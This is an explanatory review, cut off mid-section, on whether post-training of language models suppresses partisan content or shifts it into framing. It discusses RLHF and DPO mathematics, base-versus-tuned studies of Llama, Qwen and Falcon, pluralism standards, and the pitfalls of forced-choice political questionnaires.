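# Do instruction tuning and RLHF suppress political content in language models or move it into style and framing?

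## What post-training changes, and what suppression and relocation would mean

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, they train it on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, to assign probabilities to the next token (a word or a fragment of a word). This produces a base model. Post-training is all the training after that. It produces a tuned model, which answers requests instead of just continuing text. Developers usually put "instruct" or "chat" in a tuned model's name. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on tuned models.

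Base and tuned models can write about politics very differently. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the same 84 unfinished sentences to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model described the Medicare proposal neutrally, and it called abortion a complex and sensitive topic before listing arguments on each side.

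The partisan voice disappeared from the text, but what happened to it is less clear. Post-training may have made partisan content rare, moved it into wording and emphasis, or left it inside the model with no effect on the output. It may also have introduced a political tilt of its own. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of what post-training does.

### From base model to tuned model

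A base model continues whatever text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. When the text is about a contested policy, the model writes like the kind of author the opening words suggest.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, usually comes first. Developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, using the same loss function as in pretraining. OpenAI used roughly ten thousand examples for InstructGPT in 2022, by Lambert's account, and the open Tülu 3 recipe used about a million in 2024, most of them synthetic. The model learns whatever the answers have in common, including their register (their general manner, such as a formal numbered overview)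 and any political slant.

Preference training follows. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score r. They fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

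The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally PPO, makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Two other methods, DPO and GRPO, come up often. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the reinforcement learning but simplifies it. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer becomes more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the rest of the group (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). This removes the extra network PPO needs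 to estimate how good an average answer would be. Many developers now use GRPO with rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests.

People use the name "RLHF" loosely for all of this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own report, describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, the developers sampled answers from the current best model, typically 10 to 30 per prompt, used a reward model to choose the best, and used those answers for supervised tuning (a procedure called rejection sampling). Then they applied DPO. They also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute and performed better. Human preferences therefore shaped Llama 3.1 heavily, but no stage used reinforcement learning. Yet *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that Meta's model card lists supervised tuning and RLHF, and *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), a study of prose style, labels the tuned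 Llama 3.1 8B "post-RLHF". A result on Llama 3.1 is evidence about supervised tuning, rejection sampling and DPO. As Tam also points out, it is an open question whether it carries over to models trained with PPO.

According to Meta's report, in later rounds the developers added system prompts (standing instructions to the model) to steer the sampled answers towards a desired tone, style or format. This bears directly on framing because it made tone an explicit target of the selection.

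### What the training objective allows

RLHF and DPO share one objective, and GRPO in its standard form includes the same penalty:

maximize E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π_base(y) is the probability that the model gave to y at the start of preference training, and E[r(y)] is the average reward of the trained model's answers. The starting model is usually the instruction-tuned model rather than the raw base model. The KL divergence measures drift from the starting model as the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the trained model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows when the trained model gives high probability to answers that were unlikely under the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drift.

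This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

In words, the ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. An answer with a poor reward becomes rarer, possibly much rarer, but every answer the starting model could have written remains possible because the factor is never zero.

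Suppose that a prompt about a contested policy gets a progressive continuation 45% of the time, a conservative one 45% of the time and a balanced one 10% of the time. Suppose also that the balanced answer gets 3 more points of reward than either partisan one. By the formula for raters' choices, raters then prefer the balanced answer to either partisan one about 95% of the time. If β is 0.5, the balanced answer's weight grows by a factor of exp(3/0.5), or about 403.

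| Continuation | Before | Weight after reward | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 45% | 0.45 | 1.1% |
| Conservative | 45% | 0.45 | 1.1% |
| Balanced | 10% | 40.3 | 97.8% |

Someone who drew ten answers from the new model would have about an 80% chance of seeing no partisan ones. The model still gives partisan answers, in the same one-to-one ratio as before. The average lean is zero in both columns, so a study that reported only the average would miss the fall in partisan answers from 90% to about 2%.

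*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) has terms for this kind of shift. A model is distributionally pluralistic if its answers, over many samples, vary as the opinions of some population do. It is Overton-pluralistic if it sets out the whole range of reasonable views in a single answer. The toy model loses variety across answers and gains variety within each one. Using multiple-choice survey questions, Sorensen and colleagues found less distributional pluralism in real models after tuning. For Llama 2 13B, the distance between the model's answer distribution and that of US respondents rose from 0.37 before tuning to 0.53 after (zero would mean identical distributions). The distance also rose in nearly all their other comparisons.

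The toy example can also produce slanted framing in two ways. Suppose the balanced 10% consists of 7% that give the progressive arguments more room and 3% that favor the conservative ones, and both get the same reward. After training, the two make up about 68% and 29% of all answers. The 7-to-3 slant among balanced answers is unchanged, but it now affects nearly all of the output instead of a tenth. Suppose instead that the balanced answers start out evenly split and raters prefer one slant to the other 62% of the time, a reward gap of half a point. Training then creates a new slant of roughly 73 to 27. With β at 0.1, the value Meta used for DPO in Llama 3, the ideal solution would turn the same mild preference into odds of about 150 to 1.

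Real training runs only approximate the ideal solution, so none of these figures is a forecast. The formula also leaves out instruction tuning, which pulls the model towards a fixed set of answers, whatever they are, and has no penalty for drifting from the base model. The mathematics gives a reason not to assume that a partisan voice missing from the output is gone from the model, but it can't establish what happened in a particular model.

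### Looking inside the model

The formula also leaves out how a model computes its probabilities. As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers per token. The model's weights stay fixed after training, but it computes new activations for every prompt. It then computes the next token's probabilities from the final layer's activation for the last token.

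Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish Republican from Democratic text using only the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain partisan information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model by adding a chosen list of numbers to its activations as it writes, then check whether the text changes.

### Four hypotheses

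Suppression means that post-training makes partisan content rare or absent in the output. The tuned model takes no side, and its choice of words and arguments favors no side either.

Relocation means that explicit stance declines while partisan content in the framing persists or grows. Stance is the position a text takes on an issue. Framing is how the text presents the issue, including its word choice, order, emphasis and caveats, and whom it credits or blames. For example, a model can decline to take a position on a tax but still open its answer with the people the tax hurts.

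Disconnection means that partisan information remains inside the model but no longer drives what it writes. Tam reports this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B.

The last possibility is a new lean, a systematic tilt towards one side that the base model lacked. The main candidate is the leftward shift that several studies find on political questionnaires after tuning.

| Hypothesis | Stance in open answers | Framing | Forced-choice answers | Internal representations |
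|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Rare or absent | Partisan slant falls along with stance | Refusals, or a weaker lean than before | No prediction about the inside; outright erasure would make probes fail |
| Relocation | Declines | Slant persists or grows | May keep the base model's lean | Partisan information remains and still affects wording |
| Disconnection | Declines | Slant falls, because the information no longer reaches the text | Little link between the answers and the partisan information inside | Probes still work; steering changes the text less than in the base model |
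| New lean | May be absent, or on one side | Shifts towards one side | Shift towards one side | Changes that favor one side when the model answers |

Forced-choice answers, which come from questionnaires that make the model pick a side, separate the hypotheses less well than the measures in the other columns. Even a model that never produces an opinion unprompted still puts more probability on "agree" or on "disagree" when those are the only options.

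Several of the hypotheses can hold at once. Disconnection describes the inside of a model and suppression describes its output, so disconnection could be how suppression happens. A new lean could appear on questionnaires while open answers stay balanced. Relocation conflicts with both suppression and disconnection because partisan slant in framing would persist or grow under relocation but fall under the other two. Relocation could still be right on some topics and suppression or disconnection on others.

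### What would count as evidence of relocation

Relocation is a claim about change, so testing it requires measuring both stance and framing in the same model before and after training. For the claim to hold, stance must fall while partisan slant in the framing holds steady or rises. A slanted answer from a tuned model provides only one of these four measurements. That slant could have come from pretraining or from tuning, or it could be what remains of a much larger slant that tuning reduced.

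A difference between companies' models is easy to mistake for an effect of training, as research on em dashes, a style marker with no political content, shows. *The Last Fingerprint* counted em dashes in essays on ten topics from the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found 0.49 per thousand words before tuning and none after. It also reports 14.03 per thousand for OpenAI and claims that RLHF amplified em dash use. But it compared base and tuned versions only for Llama. Without an OpenAI base model for comparison, we can't tell how much of the difference between the companies' models came from training.

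Comparing a base model with its tuned version takes care because the two usually receive different kinds of prompts. A base model has no chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's message from the reply, so researchers usually give it plain text to complete. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a study of why models go along with users' mistakes, reworded the tuned model's prompts to match the base model's. Some components of Llama 3.1 8B then had almost the same effect in both versions, while a group of components in earlier layers had more than twice the effect in the tuned one. Without the matching, the wording of the prompts could have explained that gap.

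A drop in loaded words after tuning may reflect only a change of genre. Base models often write advocacy, while tuned models usually write overviews, and an op-ed has more loaded words than an overview regardless of the politics of either. It is fairer to compare the tuned model's overviews with those the base model sometimes writes, which can be collected by drawing many samples or by prompting the base model with the opening of an overview. In the toy example, this comparison would separate the inherited 7-to-3 slant from the one that raters created.

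Researchers can do all of this with open models such as Llama and Tülu, but not with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because outsiders have no access to their base models. A slant in those chatbots' answers could therefore reflect relocation, a new lean added in post-training, or a slant already in the base model.

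## Balanced and hedged answers to open questions

Tam's 84 unfinished sentences cover contested policies, historical events, science and a few everyday matters. The table below shows how Llama 3.1 8B continued four of them before and after tuning, including the abortion and Medicare examples from earlier. The ACLU (American Civil Liberties Union) is usually associated with the left.

| Prompt | Base model | Tuned model |
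|---|---|---|
| Abortion access in America should be | "a right, not a privilege", then a complaint that most counties have no provider | Calls the topic complex and sensitive, then lists arguments for and against |
| Medicare for All would | "be a disaster for the American people", then an attack on Democrats | Describes a proposed reform that would cover all citizens |
| The ACLU fights for | Speaks as the ACLU: "We work to ensure that people in prison are treated with dignity" | Writes out the group's full name, then lists "several key issues" |
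| The best way to cook a steak is | To sear it and finish it in the oven | "a matter of personal preference", then a list of methods |

The base model is partisan in both directions, depending on the prompt. It called both Medicare for All and Donald Trump's effect on the environment a "disaster." It wrote as the ACLU in one continuation and as the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in another. The tuned model described both organizations instead of writing as them.

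Tam reports that the tuned model gave neutral output on all 84 prompts, but provides no coding scheme or definition of "neutral" and reports no independent raters or rate of agreement. Of the printed political answers, only the one on abortion sets out arguments for and against. The rest describe their subject or list its features, and a description can favor a side through what it includes.

Tam uses the steak prompt as a control because it has no partisan answer. The base model gave one cooking method, while the tuned model presented the choice as a matter of preference and listed several, though Tam treats their advice as much the same. At least some of the change on political prompts must therefore come from a general tendency to hedge by listing options.

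Another problem is that the two columns differ in genre and task as well as in politics. "The ACLU fights for" could open a page on the ACLU's own website, with "We work to ensure" as the next line. The tuned model's abortion answer includes an offer to "provide a neutral summary", which makes sense only as a reply to someone.

### Llama 2 before and after tuning

An older experiment handles the genre problem better because it asked both models real questions in the same query-and-answer format. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The results are too old to describe current chatbots, but few later studies have examined open answers from a base model and its tuned version in this much detail.

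Lake and colleagues used 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and drew five answers to each from three systems: the Llama 2 base model, its tuned version Llama 2 Chat, and the base model with a longer prompt containing instructions for a helpful assistant and three sample exchanges. Using such a prompt, a technique called in-context alignment, changes what the model writes without changing its weights.

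| System | Average words per answer | Self-similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 37 | 0.17 |
| Base with assistant-style prompt | 203 | 0.23 |
| Chat | 412 | 0.36 |

Self-similarity is the number of distinct word stems that two answers to the same question share, divided by the number that appear in either. Length alone can't explain the rise, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Lake and colleagues also tested, scored 0.45 with answers that averaged only 98 words.

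GPT-4 then sorted every answer into "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no", and few were "both". Most of the chat model's were "both".

To see whether a model took the same stance each time, Lake and colleagues computed the entropy of its five answers to each question:

H = −Σ p · log₂(p)

Here p is the share of the five answers in each category. Three "yes" answers and two "no" answers give an entropy of −(0.6 · log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 · log₂ 0.4), or 0.97 bits. Five "both" answers give 0. The chat model's entropies were much lower than the base model's.

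Five "yes" answers also give an entropy of 0, so low entropy shows consistency but doesn't measure balance. It has to be read alongside the counts of each stance. Five answers are a small sample. A model that answers "yes" 80% of the time will give five "yes" answers in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which hides its minority answer.

The assistant-style prompt moved the base model in the same direction as tuning, towards more "both" answers and more consistency. Lake and colleagues went further by adding sample answers from the chat model and a short summary of the answer they wanted. The closest of five base answers then had an overlap of 0.31 with the chat model's answer, not far from the 0.36 between the chat model's own answers. Neither prompt was neutral, because the summary supplied much of the content and the original assistant prompt allowed the model to decline controversial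 topics. Still, the base model could evidently write balanced overviews before any tuning, though it rarely did so when the prompt was just a question.

### Variety within an answer and across answers

Lake and colleagues interpret their results as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism, meaning that the chat model's answers vary less from one to the next but each contains more views. Sorensen and colleagues define the Overton window as the set of all reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

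Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference between Overton and distributional pluralism with a question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. A model with Overton pluralism describes all three positions every time. A model with distributional pluralism argues for broad expansion in 50% of its answers, for expansion with exemptions in 30% and for no change in 20%. A model that always gives the same three-part overview fully meets the Overton standard but not the distributional one, which is why Sorensen and colleagues warn that the two can conflict.

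Both standards require a human reference, and Lake and colleagues had none. The base model's answers varied, but nobody checked whether they varied as the public's opinions do. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that a model can produce many different answers without covering the views people hold. "Both" means only that GPT-4 found something from the "yes" side and something from the "no" side in an answer, which may not cover the window.

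Disagreements often have more than two sides. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans for their views on 60 questions and grouped them by which of the other participants' statements they agreed with. They found six distinct viewpoints on gun control. Participants then rated how well answers from eight tuned models represented their own perspective. An answer covered a viewpoint if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

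The models covered between 35% and 41% of viewpoints on average. An answer that satisfied exactly one group per question would have scored about 17%. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted viewpoints by how many people held them, every model except DeepSeek V3 scored lower than an answer that satisfied only the largest group would have. They also compared coverage with ratings of political slant from an earlier study, and the models with broader coverage tended to be rated as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish that pattern, but the researchers plausibly suggest that a bland, centrist answer can look neutral because it leaves views out.

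Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested no base models, so none of this shows that tuning narrowed coverage. A 37-word answer that argues one side would probably cover less than one that presents both. Still, their result means that a "both" label is only limited evidence of broad coverage.

Further training can also widen coverage. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used GRPO to train small tuned models, rewarding them for covering a reference list of perspectives on everyday social situations. An automatic coverage score for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 16.6 to 46.7. Asking the original model for several perspectives raised it to only 27.2. How widely a model covers perspectives therefore depends partly on what developers reward.

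Full coverage isn't always desirable either. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance, where an answer gives two sides equal standing although the evidence favors one. For example, Lake and colleagues' controversial questions include whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and changing the answer from "no" to "both" would not improve it.

### What balance keeps and what it loses

Lake and colleagues argue that tuning suppresses little of value. In their view, the chat model puts the useful information that the base model spreads over several answers into one, and drops the rest. They tested this by comparing five base answers with one chat answer to the same question. GPT-4 rated how much of the information in each base answer was missing from the chat answer and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with new information tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful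 ones mostly repeated what the chat answer covered.

This is weak evidence about politics. For this test, the paper reports results only on a separate set of 50 general questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is, and not on the 434 controversial questions. The larger set also mixes social disputes with questions like whether Pluto is a planet, and the paper gives no separate figures for political questions.

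The test would also miss the loss of a partisan voice on any set of questions, because GPT-4 was told to ignore tone and consider only whether the base answer added information. By this standard, a campaign speech adds nothing to an overview that reports all of its arguments. A one-line opinion could also disappear without counting as a loss of useful content, because the helpfulness rating works against blunt opinions. On the controversial questions, the base model's short answers averaged 2.21 out of 5 and the chat model's answers averaged 4.78.

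Suppose a base model answers "yes" to some question 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. Each answer gives one side with conviction, and a reader who samples five answers has a 91% chance of seeing both sides. After tuning, every reader gets nearly the same answer, which presents both sides. The model still includes the arguments but attributes them to supporters and critics.

The claim that balance isn't suppression is partly right. Balanced answers still include partisan arguments, but the model's default answers rarely take a side and vary little from one to the next.

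### Balance, hedging and refusal

"Neutral" covers at least three kinds of answer. A balanced answer presents the case for each side. A hedged answer weakens or withholds a commitment through caveats, and may still lean one way. A refusal declines the question. Coding schemes sort the three differently, which affects what a study finds. Lake and colleagues' scheme has four categories. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a study of newer models, uses three: support, neutral and oppose. The table applies both schemes to invented answers to the question "Should gun laws be stricter?"

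| Type | Invented answer | Likely code, Lake and colleagues | Likely code, Bhatia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | Supporters expect fewer deaths. Opponents fear for self-defense and constitutional rights. | Both | Neutral |
| Hedging | Some stricter rules would probably help, though the evidence is mixed. | Yes | Support, perhaps partly neutral |
| Refusal | I don't share opinions on political topics. | Other | Neutral |

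A rise in "neutral" answers could mean that a model now explains both sides or that it explains neither. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible, and equal approval, from people on opposing sides. They point out that a refusal can have no slant and still fail this standard. Some tests that compare answers to matched left- and right-coded requests also penalize caution, even when a model is equally cautious with both sides.

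Stray and colleagues had GPT 5.4 write balanced answers in a fixed format, with one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on trade-offs. Across 20 contested US issues and 7,434 participants, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5 percentage points on average. The balanced answers also met the standard more often than the default answers that GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama gave in 2026.

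### One-sided answers on request

A model that gives balanced answers by default may still write partisan ones when asked. Stray and colleagues also had GPT 5.4 argue each side alone for all 200 of their political prompts, as a comparison for the balanced answers. The model could still write as a partisan after post-training.

But training can damage that ability. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish two effects. In default collapse, a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective. In steerability loss, the model also gets worse at adopting another perspective when a user explicitly asks it to. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of cultural-value questions, such as individual freedom against loyalty to the group, and tested them at intervals.

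All three models started out highly steerable towards either side. As training went on, their default answers moved to the trained side and they became less able to follow instructions to take the other side. Supervised tuning, DPO and RLHF all had both effects. When the models failed, it was usually because they could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view. In only a small share of failures did they recognize the right answer but not give it. They could argue the other side in free text for longer than they could choose it from two options, but that ability declined too.

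Dierking and colleagues used deliberately one-sided training in these experiments. They didn't test whether a model's ability to argue one side also erodes when developers reward balanced answers. But they started with GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI had already tuned, and it could still take either side of these questions.

How readily a model expresses a political position seems to depend on both the model and the position. *POW* (2025) used writing tasks to draw out political positions indirectly and found that some developers' models would express a wider range of views than others. Extreme authoritarian positions and right-wing liberal ones rarely appeared. The study had no base models for comparison, so tuning is only one possible reason for these patterns.

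### Newer base and tuned models

Bhatia and colleagues come closest to repeating the Llama 2 stance comparison on newer models. They tuned base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 (2025) themselves, so they could trace a change to particular data. They asked the models 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

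The shift toward neutral answers depended heavily on the supervised data. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, that probability rose by only 0.01, while the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the model picked up GPT-3.5's neutral, refusal-style answers from WildChat, so some of the 0.38 increase may reflect refusals rather than balanced answers.

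Bhatia and colleagues then trained on UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, using PPO, DPO and a variant called SimPO. All three methods reduced neutrality on abortion, immigration and climate change, by between 0.05 and 0.24. They call these changes minimal, though the largest is not small compared with the gain from WildChat. At least with these datasets, the models learned a neutral manner by imitating neutral examples, and preference training made them somewhat less neutral.

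Answers can also start to lose variety during supervised tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that in one line of models, supervised tuning alone cut the variety of answers to school math problems to 36% of the base model's level. Reinforcement learning without a supervised stage typically kept over 90% across the tasks tested. Math problems have right answers, so the loss there may be harmless, and it doesn't show at which stage political answers lose variety.

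Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, compared three base models with their developers' own tuned versions. They showed each model posts by politicians from around the world and asked it to choose "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure". The share of "neutral" answers rose with tuning in all three pairs: from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma 3 12B, from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen2.5 14B, and from 0% to 11.4% for Llama 3.1 8B.

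This effect has the same direction as in the studies of open answers, but a different size. Tam judged the same tuned Llama to be neutral on all 84 prompts, yet here it chose "neutral" only about one time in nine, although that option was always available. The prompts differ, and Osman and colleagues asked directly for the model's own stance, but the gap still suggests that much of this model's neutrality depends on being free to write an overview.

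## Forced-choice questions and the leftward shift after tuning

A forced-choice test doesn't let a model answer with a balanced overview, so it can reveal a political lean in a model whose open-ended answers look neutral. On most of these tests, tuned models choose progressive answers more often than conservative ones.

Researchers have reported this leftward lean since at least 2022. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, cite a paper from that year by Perez and colleagues as one of the studies that found mostly liberal answers. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites three later studies. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF moved models' opinions towards those of liberal, higher-income people. Rozado (2024) found left-of-center scores across 24 models, and Potter and colleagues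 (2024) found that base models started near the center and moved left after tuning. Later work measured that movement in more detail and showed that forced-choice scores can easily mislead.

### Base and tuned models on a scale of American voters

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put models and voters on one scale using the Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed 60,000 Americans around each of the 2022 and 2024 elections. They took 46 policy questions from the 2022 survey, on subjects such as abortion, gun control and healthcare.

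They scored the answers with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that best captures how respondents differ. Negative scores are on the Democratic side and positive ones on the Republican side. In 2022 the average strong Democrat scored about −3.1 and the average strong Republican about +4.2. The score simplifies voters' opinions, capturing only 32% of the variation in their answers.

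Aldahoul and colleagues then gave the questions to the base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon 3, an open model from Abu Dhabi. Each version answered every question ten times, five with "support" listed first and five with "oppose" first. The researchers computed each version's score from its most common answer to each question.

| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 questions | Shift to the left, 2024 questions |
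|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 points | 1.6 points |

On the 2022 questions, all three tuned models scored about −2.75, close to the average strong Democrat. On the 2024 questions, they scored between −1.84 and −2.66, compared with −2.53 for the average strong Democrat. Qwen's shift on the 2022 questions was nearly half the distance between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat. Llama moved least, partly because its base version already scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, between the average weak Democrat and the average strong Democrat.

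The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't show whether the models shifted during supervised tuning or preference training, or what in the training data caused the shift.

### The same shift in free-text answers

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, found a similar shift with a different method. They gave models 89 political statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. For each statement, they added a reworded version and a version with the opposite political meaning. They also worded the request in ten ways, such as "Give your opinion on the provided statement." In nine of the ten, the model could answer in its own words, and a classifier then labeled the answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

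They computed each model's score in two steps. For the left-wing statements, they subtracted the share of answers that disagreed from the share that agreed, and they did the same for the right-wing statements. Then they combined the two:

score = (right-wing result − left-wing result) / 2

Suppose a model agrees with 60% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, while it agrees with 30% of the right-wing ones and disagrees with 50%. Subtracting disagreement from agreement gives 0.4 for the left-wing statements and −0.2 for the right-wing ones, so the score is −0.3 on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Neutral answers count towards the totals, so a model that always gave a balanced answer would score zero.

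The study included four base models, from the Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral families, along with their tuned versions. The base models scored around zero, and the tuned ones scored further left in all three families. The most left-leaning models were only about halfway to the left end of the scale. GPT-4, which had no base version in the study, scored close to the center.

These models date from 2023, so the sizes of the shifts are weak evidence about current models. The direction matters more because it matches the voter survey result, even though most answers here were free text.

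### Whether base models are centrist

Base models score near the political center in both studies, which may mean that they start out centrist or that they ignore the questions. Suppose a model picks the progressive side on 80% of the questions it answers by their content, and picks at random on the others. The more questions it answers at random, the closer its lean (the share of progressive answers minus the share of conservative ones) should be to zero.

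| Answers picked at random | Progressive answers overall | Measured lean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.60 |
| Half | 65% | 0.30 |
| Four in five | 56% | 0.12 |
| All | 50% | 0 |

If tuning only taught this model to attend to the question, its measured lean could rise from 0.12 to 0.60. That would look like a sharp move to the left even though the model's content-based choices had not changed.

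A model that always picks the first option can also appear to have no political lean. Aldahoul and colleagues originally included a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, but later excluded it. Its base version answered every question with whichever of "support" and "oppose" came first. Averaged over the two orders, these answers show no lean, but they don't measure the model's politics.

If the options appear in only one order, the same habit can look like a strong political position. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the scoring formula of the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements produce an economic and a social score, each from −10 to 10. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on the economic scale and 4.36 towards authoritarian on the social one. Averaging over four arrangements of the options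 brings both scores to zero. Random answers also average zero, but a single questionnaire answered at random would typically score about 2 points from the center on the economic scale and 1.2 on the social one. Debevc and colleagues tested only tuned models. The smallest, with a billion parameters, answered no more consistently than a model that ignored the statements would.

The other three base models in the voter survey had central scores, but at most roughly 30% of their answers could have been random. Their most common answers under the two orders agreed on more than 85% of questions, and two random picks would agree half the time. Qwen's base model gave slightly more progressive answers than conservative ones, for a lean of about 0.07. Even if 30% of its answers were random, the rest would have a lean of only about 0.10. After tuning, Qwen's lean was 0.61, so random answers explain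 very little of its shift.

The order check can't detect a model that supports nearly every proposal, because such a model gives the same answer in either order. Its score would depend on how many of the survey's proposals happen to be conservative. Faulborn and colleagues' method handles this better, since a model that agrees with every statement and its opposite scores zero, though that zero doesn't show centrism. The base models they tested gave very unstable results. The base version of Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left when they asked for its opinion and far to the right when they asked it to "please respond". They discarded about a third of all answers because the classifier wasn't confident about them, and they note that base models gave worse answers than tuned ones.

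Most of these base models can fairly be described as near the center on average, though Llama 3.1 70B is an exception on the 2022 questions. Calling them centrist would be inaccurate. Qwen's nearly even split, for example, is a mix of liberal and conservative answers, much like the mix of partisan voices in the base model that Tam studied.

### Consistency and one-sidedness

Aldahoul and colleagues also suggest that tuning organizes a model's positions into "a more internally coherent profile". They measured inconsistency as the variance of a model's answers, with each conservative answer coded as +1 and each liberal one as −1. The table shows conservative answers as a share of the questions each model answered.

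| Model | Conservative answers, base | Conservative answers, tuned | Variance, base | Variance, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 41% | 21% | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 17% | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The variance averages 0.61 for voters who are strong partisans and is 0.79 for the median voter. By this measure, the tuned models are about as consistent as strong partisans.

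But the measure contains no information beyond the share of conservative answers. Variance is the average of the squared answers minus the square of the average answer. Since every answer is +1 or −1, every squared answer is 1, and therefore:

variance = 1 − (average answer)²

Llama's base model gave 12 conservative answers and 34 liberal ones. Scoring these as +1 and −1 gives an average of −22/46, or −0.48, and a variance of 1 − 0.48², which is the published 0.77. A model that moves towards either side must therefore score as more consistent. A weighted coin that landed on "liberal" 80% of the time would have a variance of about 0.64, close to a strong partisan's, without having any views.

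The drop in variance is therefore another measure of the leftward shift. A test of coherence would need to compare answers that should be consistent, such as a model's answers to a proposal and to its reversal.

The tuned models that people use are also less uniform than their average variance of 0.60 might suggest. On a scale where the average strong Democrat is 0 and the average strong Republican is 1, Mistral Large scored −0.34 on abortion but 0.84 on policing. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were left of the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were right of the average strong Republican's.

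### The objection that forced choice forbids balance

Tam argues that the reported lean may come from the tests themselves. On a forced-choice question about whether the government should regulate corporations more, a model has to pick a side and can't answer that there are arguments on both. Its default choice may happen to match the answer scored as progressive. On this view, a lean on the Political Compass Test doesn't show that a model has a political orientation, and it is consistent with neutral answers to open-ended questions.

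Aldahoul and colleagues' main check on their results was to change the wording. Their standard prompt told the model to pretend to be a US voter. They tried three rewordings of it, a version without the pretense and a version that asked for an answer "as an LLM". They compared the answers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

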